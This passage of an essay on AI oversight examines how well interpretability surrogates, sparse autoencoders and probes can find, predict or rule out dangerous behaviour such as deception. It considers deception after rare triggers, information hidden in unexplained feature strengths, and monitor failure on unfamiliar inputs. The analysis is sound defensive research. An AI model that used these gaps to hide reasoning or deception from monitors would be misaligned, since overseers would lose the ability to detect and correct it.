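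In 79 further models, which turned English statements into questions, another attention pattern also predicted which rule a model would apply to new sentences, but removing that pattern changed almost nothing. An overseer can therefore make good predictions from signs that play no causal part. However, Li and colleagues learned what the signs meant from hundreds of similar networks, which an overseer of one large model doesn't have.

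The effects of interventions on familiar data didn't reliably predict their effects on new data. Forcing attention to be uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often considerably changed accuracy on new strings. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. A quarter of the attention heads of one type also switched from marking non-violations to marking violations on the new strings. However, Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which features with a causal role on familiar inputs predicted errors on new inputs better than other features did.

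Some of the one-layer networks classified new strings by the first bracket alone, a rule that had no detectable effect on familiar strings. This rule gets half of the familiar invalid strings wrong, so networks with at least 99% accuracy can't have been using it there. Li and colleagues think the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. A surrogate could explain everything these networks did on familiar strings and still leave the rule out.

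### Would explaining 99.9% be enough?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that partial understanding can ever justify high confidence. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence without a breakthrough, and suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Interpretability tools make errors, and it is hard to know how much of a model one must understand before concluding that it has no mechanism for deception. He still wants to use interpretability alongside other imperfect safeguards, because they may catch different cases.

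The arithmetic supports Nanda's doubts. Demonstrating 99.9% reliability by trial would require stopping about 3,000 realistic attempts at catastrophe without a miss. Combining safeguards looks more promising, but only if their failures are independent. In that case, three safeguards that each miss 10% of attempts would together miss only 0.1%. If one attempt in 50 is disguised well enough to defeat all three, they would miss at least 2%.

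A reader of Nanda's post proposed a way around the problem. Someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out any deception in the remaining 0.1%. If this surrogate was capable enough, it could do safety research or oversee other models. Its fidelity to the original network would matter much less, because people would rely on the surrogate instead, and it would only have to be capable and safe.

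Current surrogates are far from capable enough. Another participant in the discussion estimated that the best explanations account for only 20 to 50% of the small parts they address. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced the activations at one layer of Llama-3-8B with an autoencoder's reconstruction. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original 67% of the time at layer 30, the best of the eight layers they tried, and less than 1% of the time at layer 4. Even with 99.9% agreement per token, a 1,000-token answer would match the original exactly only 37% of the time, although many of the differences would be harmless.

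Safety is harder to establish than the proposal suggests, because a readable part can carry information that its label doesn't cover. A feature has a label, such as "legal text", and also an exact strength. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an average of 235 active features per token. If each strength carried only four bits of information beyond the label, there would be 940 unexplained bits per token. A very capable system might hide information there. High scores don't rule this out. Parameter decomposition with all its pieces switched on recovers about 99.9% of its small network's improvement over uniform guessing, but those pieces together make up nearly the whole network, and most of them remain unexplained.

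Supporters of a related argument say that explaining 99.9% of a model's loss would cover almost everything important that training had put into the model. A deceptive model would presumably think about deception on a large share of its inputs, so a surrogate without that reasoning would have a noticeably higher loss. They accept that the unexplained 0.1% could still be fatal, and that someone could have inserted a hidden trigger by other means.

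How much the 0.1% leaves out depends on how often the danger affects the output. In the earlier word-count example, 0.1% of the modern model's improvement would allow a 10-bit error on one word in 800. The argument is therefore reasonable for a model whose deception constantly affects its predictions, but not for one that deceives only after a rare signal. The first-bracket rule is also a problem for the argument, because it arose in ordinary training and had no measurable effect on familiar data.

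Sharkey suggests that auditing for deception might require explaining only 0.0001% of a network. That could be right if the auditor finds the deception, but it doesn't help an auditor who finds nothing. If a single mechanism could be anywhere in the network, a random 10% sample has only a 10% chance of including it, however small the mechanism is.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how, by December 2025, Nanda's team had moved away from seeking complete understanding and towards work that researchers can test on concrete tasks with current models. One of its examples is Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, where simple changes to a model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

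Gerard Boxo, in *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, objects that this only postpones the need for deep understanding until someone has to validate the tool. A deception probe trained on a few examples can generalise surprisingly well, but an overseer still needs to know whether it works on deception unlike those examples. The results on new inputs support Boxo's objection. How serious the objection is depends on how the overseer wants to use the tool.

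### Different standards for different uses

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a rough explanation might be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while guarantees need a precise one. The evidence supports somewhat more specific conditions:

| | Finding a problem | Predicting behaviour | Ruling a behaviour out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Any that produce useful leads | A stated kind, similar to those in actual use | Every input in a stated set |
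| Acceptable error | High, if checking a lead takes little compute | Well below the rate of the behaviour | Largest error smaller than the safety margin |
| Remainder | Can be large | Measured, and watched during use | Limited by a proof |
| Main test | Confirming the problem in the full network | Unfamiliar kinds of input, with interventions | A proof, or a search for failures if a weaker claim is enough |

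### Finding a problem

A surrogate whose leads are usually wrong can still be good at finding problems. If one lead in 20 is real and checking each lead takes 100 runs of the full network, confirming a problem takes 2,000 runs on average. Random testing would take about a million runs to find one case of a one-in-a-million failure.

A finding from a partial model has to be confirmed on the full network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a circuit graph primarily explains the replacement model. It is a hypothesis about the original network until someone intervenes on that network and sees the predicted effect.

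Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three criteria, adapted from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, that make this test more exact. Suppose an auditor thinks that certain activations represent "this is a test":

- A classifier should be able to tell from the activations whether the input is a test.
- Removing that information should make the network worse at whatever it uses the information for.
- Copying the activations from a test into an ordinary conversation should make the network treat the conversation as a test.

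A probe with high accuracy meets only the first criterion. If all three are met, the auditor has good evidence of a real mechanism, even without understanding the rest of the network. That evidence may not be enough to convince other people. One of Nanda's readers doubted that evidence from inside a model would persuade anyone that it was deceptive, so an auditor should also try to find an input on which the full network visibly misbehaves.

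Researchers can also test a method on networks whose workings they already know. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a transformer built so that its MLP output is a sum of a few known directions. In that test, a transcoder's reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower than an autoencoder's, and the directions it found were about 53% closer to the true ones by cosine similarity. This is a good reason to try the transcoder first, but ordinary networks may not have this simple structure.

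### Predicting behaviour

Anyone using a surrogate for prediction has to state which inputs the predictions cover and test it on whole categories that it wasn't built on. For the Java model, a random test set would have given 75% agreement, but agreement was only 61% when whole programming languages were left out. An overseer who expects new kinds of input should plan around the lower figure, or around the worst category if there are several. The same applies to interventions, because their effects on familiar strings were only weakly related to their effects on new ones.

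Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal turn measurements of a surrogate into a limit on the original network's loss:

network's loss ≤ surrogate's loss + average gap between the losses + Δ · η

In this formula, Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B, and η is the share of inputs that need a feature missing from an earlier calibration sample. Mixing each prediction equally with uniform guessing keeps the loss finite. For layer 30, the three terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits. With an allowance for sampling error from 10,000 test samples, the limit is 7.9 bits, compared with 17.0 for uniform guessing. For layers 4 to 16, the limit stays above 17.0 bits regardless of the number of samples.

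Testing Llama directly on the same number of samples gives a much tighter limit of 5.5 bits, and measuring the gap requires running Llama anyway. The surrogate therefore doesn't help someone who only wants to know the network's loss. The calculation does show at which layers an autoencoder preserves enough to be worth studying. Even at those layers, it limits only the average loss on new inputs from the same distribution, so it gives very little information about rare behaviour.

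The last term could be useful in operation. With a calibration sample of 280,000 tokens, 25% of the test samples needed a feature that was absent from the calibration sample. With 2.24 million tokens, this fell to 0.3%. If the rate suddenly rises in operation, the inputs have probably changed. An overseer can detect the rise without labels or running the full network a second time.

High reconstruction error can also be a sign that a partial model is unreliable. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses sparse features from an autoencoder to adjust an image classifier. This improves accuracy when the autoencoder suits the images but can reduce it when it doesn't. The method measures how much variance the autoencoder leaves unexplained on new images and uses the unadjusted classifier when that amount is too high. A language model monitor could escalate inputs with high reconstruction error to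 the full network or a human reviewer.

Neither signal is enough by itself. A harmful input may use only familiar features and have a low reconstruction error, so the overseer should also check a random sample of the cases that raised no warning, as in a cascade.

### Ruling a behaviour out

Failing to find a mechanism in a surrogate is weak evidence that the network lacks it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the proxy fidelity problem, in which an auditor may find no circuit for deception in the surrogate even though the network has one. The mechanism could be in the part of the network that the surrogate doesn't capture, or it could be active only on inputs that nobody tried. The evidence is particularly weak when the surrogate is built only from the network's outputs, as with small decision trees.

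To rule out a behaviour, an overseer needs a limit on how much the remainder can raise its log-odds. Suppose the surrogate gives log-odds of at most −12 for revealing a password on every input in some set. If the remainder can raise this by at most 3, the network's log-odds are at most −9, a probability of about 0.012%. If the remainder can raise it by 15, the upper limit is a probability of about 95%, which is too high to rule the behaviour out.

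Whether 0.012% is low enough depends on how often the network will face the situation and how bad each failure would be, so the margin has to account for both. Over a million occasions, a 0.012% rate allows up to about 120 leaks, which might be acceptable if each leak is a minor annoyance but not if it reveals passwords to a power station.

The surrogate doesn't need to be accurate on average for this purpose, as over-approximations show. But nobody can yet prove a useful limit for a whole language model, and estimates from the weights would not be proofs.

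Without a proof, the best available test is an attack that searches for the inputs and interventions that make the surrogate and the network differ most. A failed attack supports only a weaker claim than a proof would, such as "a search with this much compute found no failure". The search has to be strong, because parameter decomposition withstood short searches but not long ones, and it should cover the parts the explanation leaves out.

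### After the network changes

Even a well-tested surrogate describes only one version of a network, so an updated version needs new tests even if its scores are the same. Among Li and colleagues' networks, those with the same design and the same near-perfect accuracy on familiar strings sometimes learned different rules because they started from different random weights. An overseer who rechecked only familiar inputs after retraining wouldn't have noticed that the rule had changed.

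Some rechecks take little compute. Running both models on 400 ordinary inputs gives about a 90% chance of detecting a rise in disagreement from 1% to 3%. The overseer can also rerun the surrogate on saved examples of rare behaviour, after confirming that the new network still behaves that way on them. Checking for rare differences nobody has seen before takes as many runs as it did the first time.

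If the surrogate has become worse, Lim and colleagues' refitting may repair it quickly. The refitting keeps the same features active but changes the direction each one writes to the network. Lim and colleagues note that this can change a feature's meaning and effects, so an overseer can't assume that the old labels still apply.

A change outside the weights can also make an explanation outdated. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a model from the system built around it, which may include tools, stored notes, repeated sampling and other models. A surrogate could correctly predict how a model responds to a single prompt but fail to predict what several copies will do when they share notes. If a company gives its model access to email, an overseer has to check the surrogate again on the new inputs.
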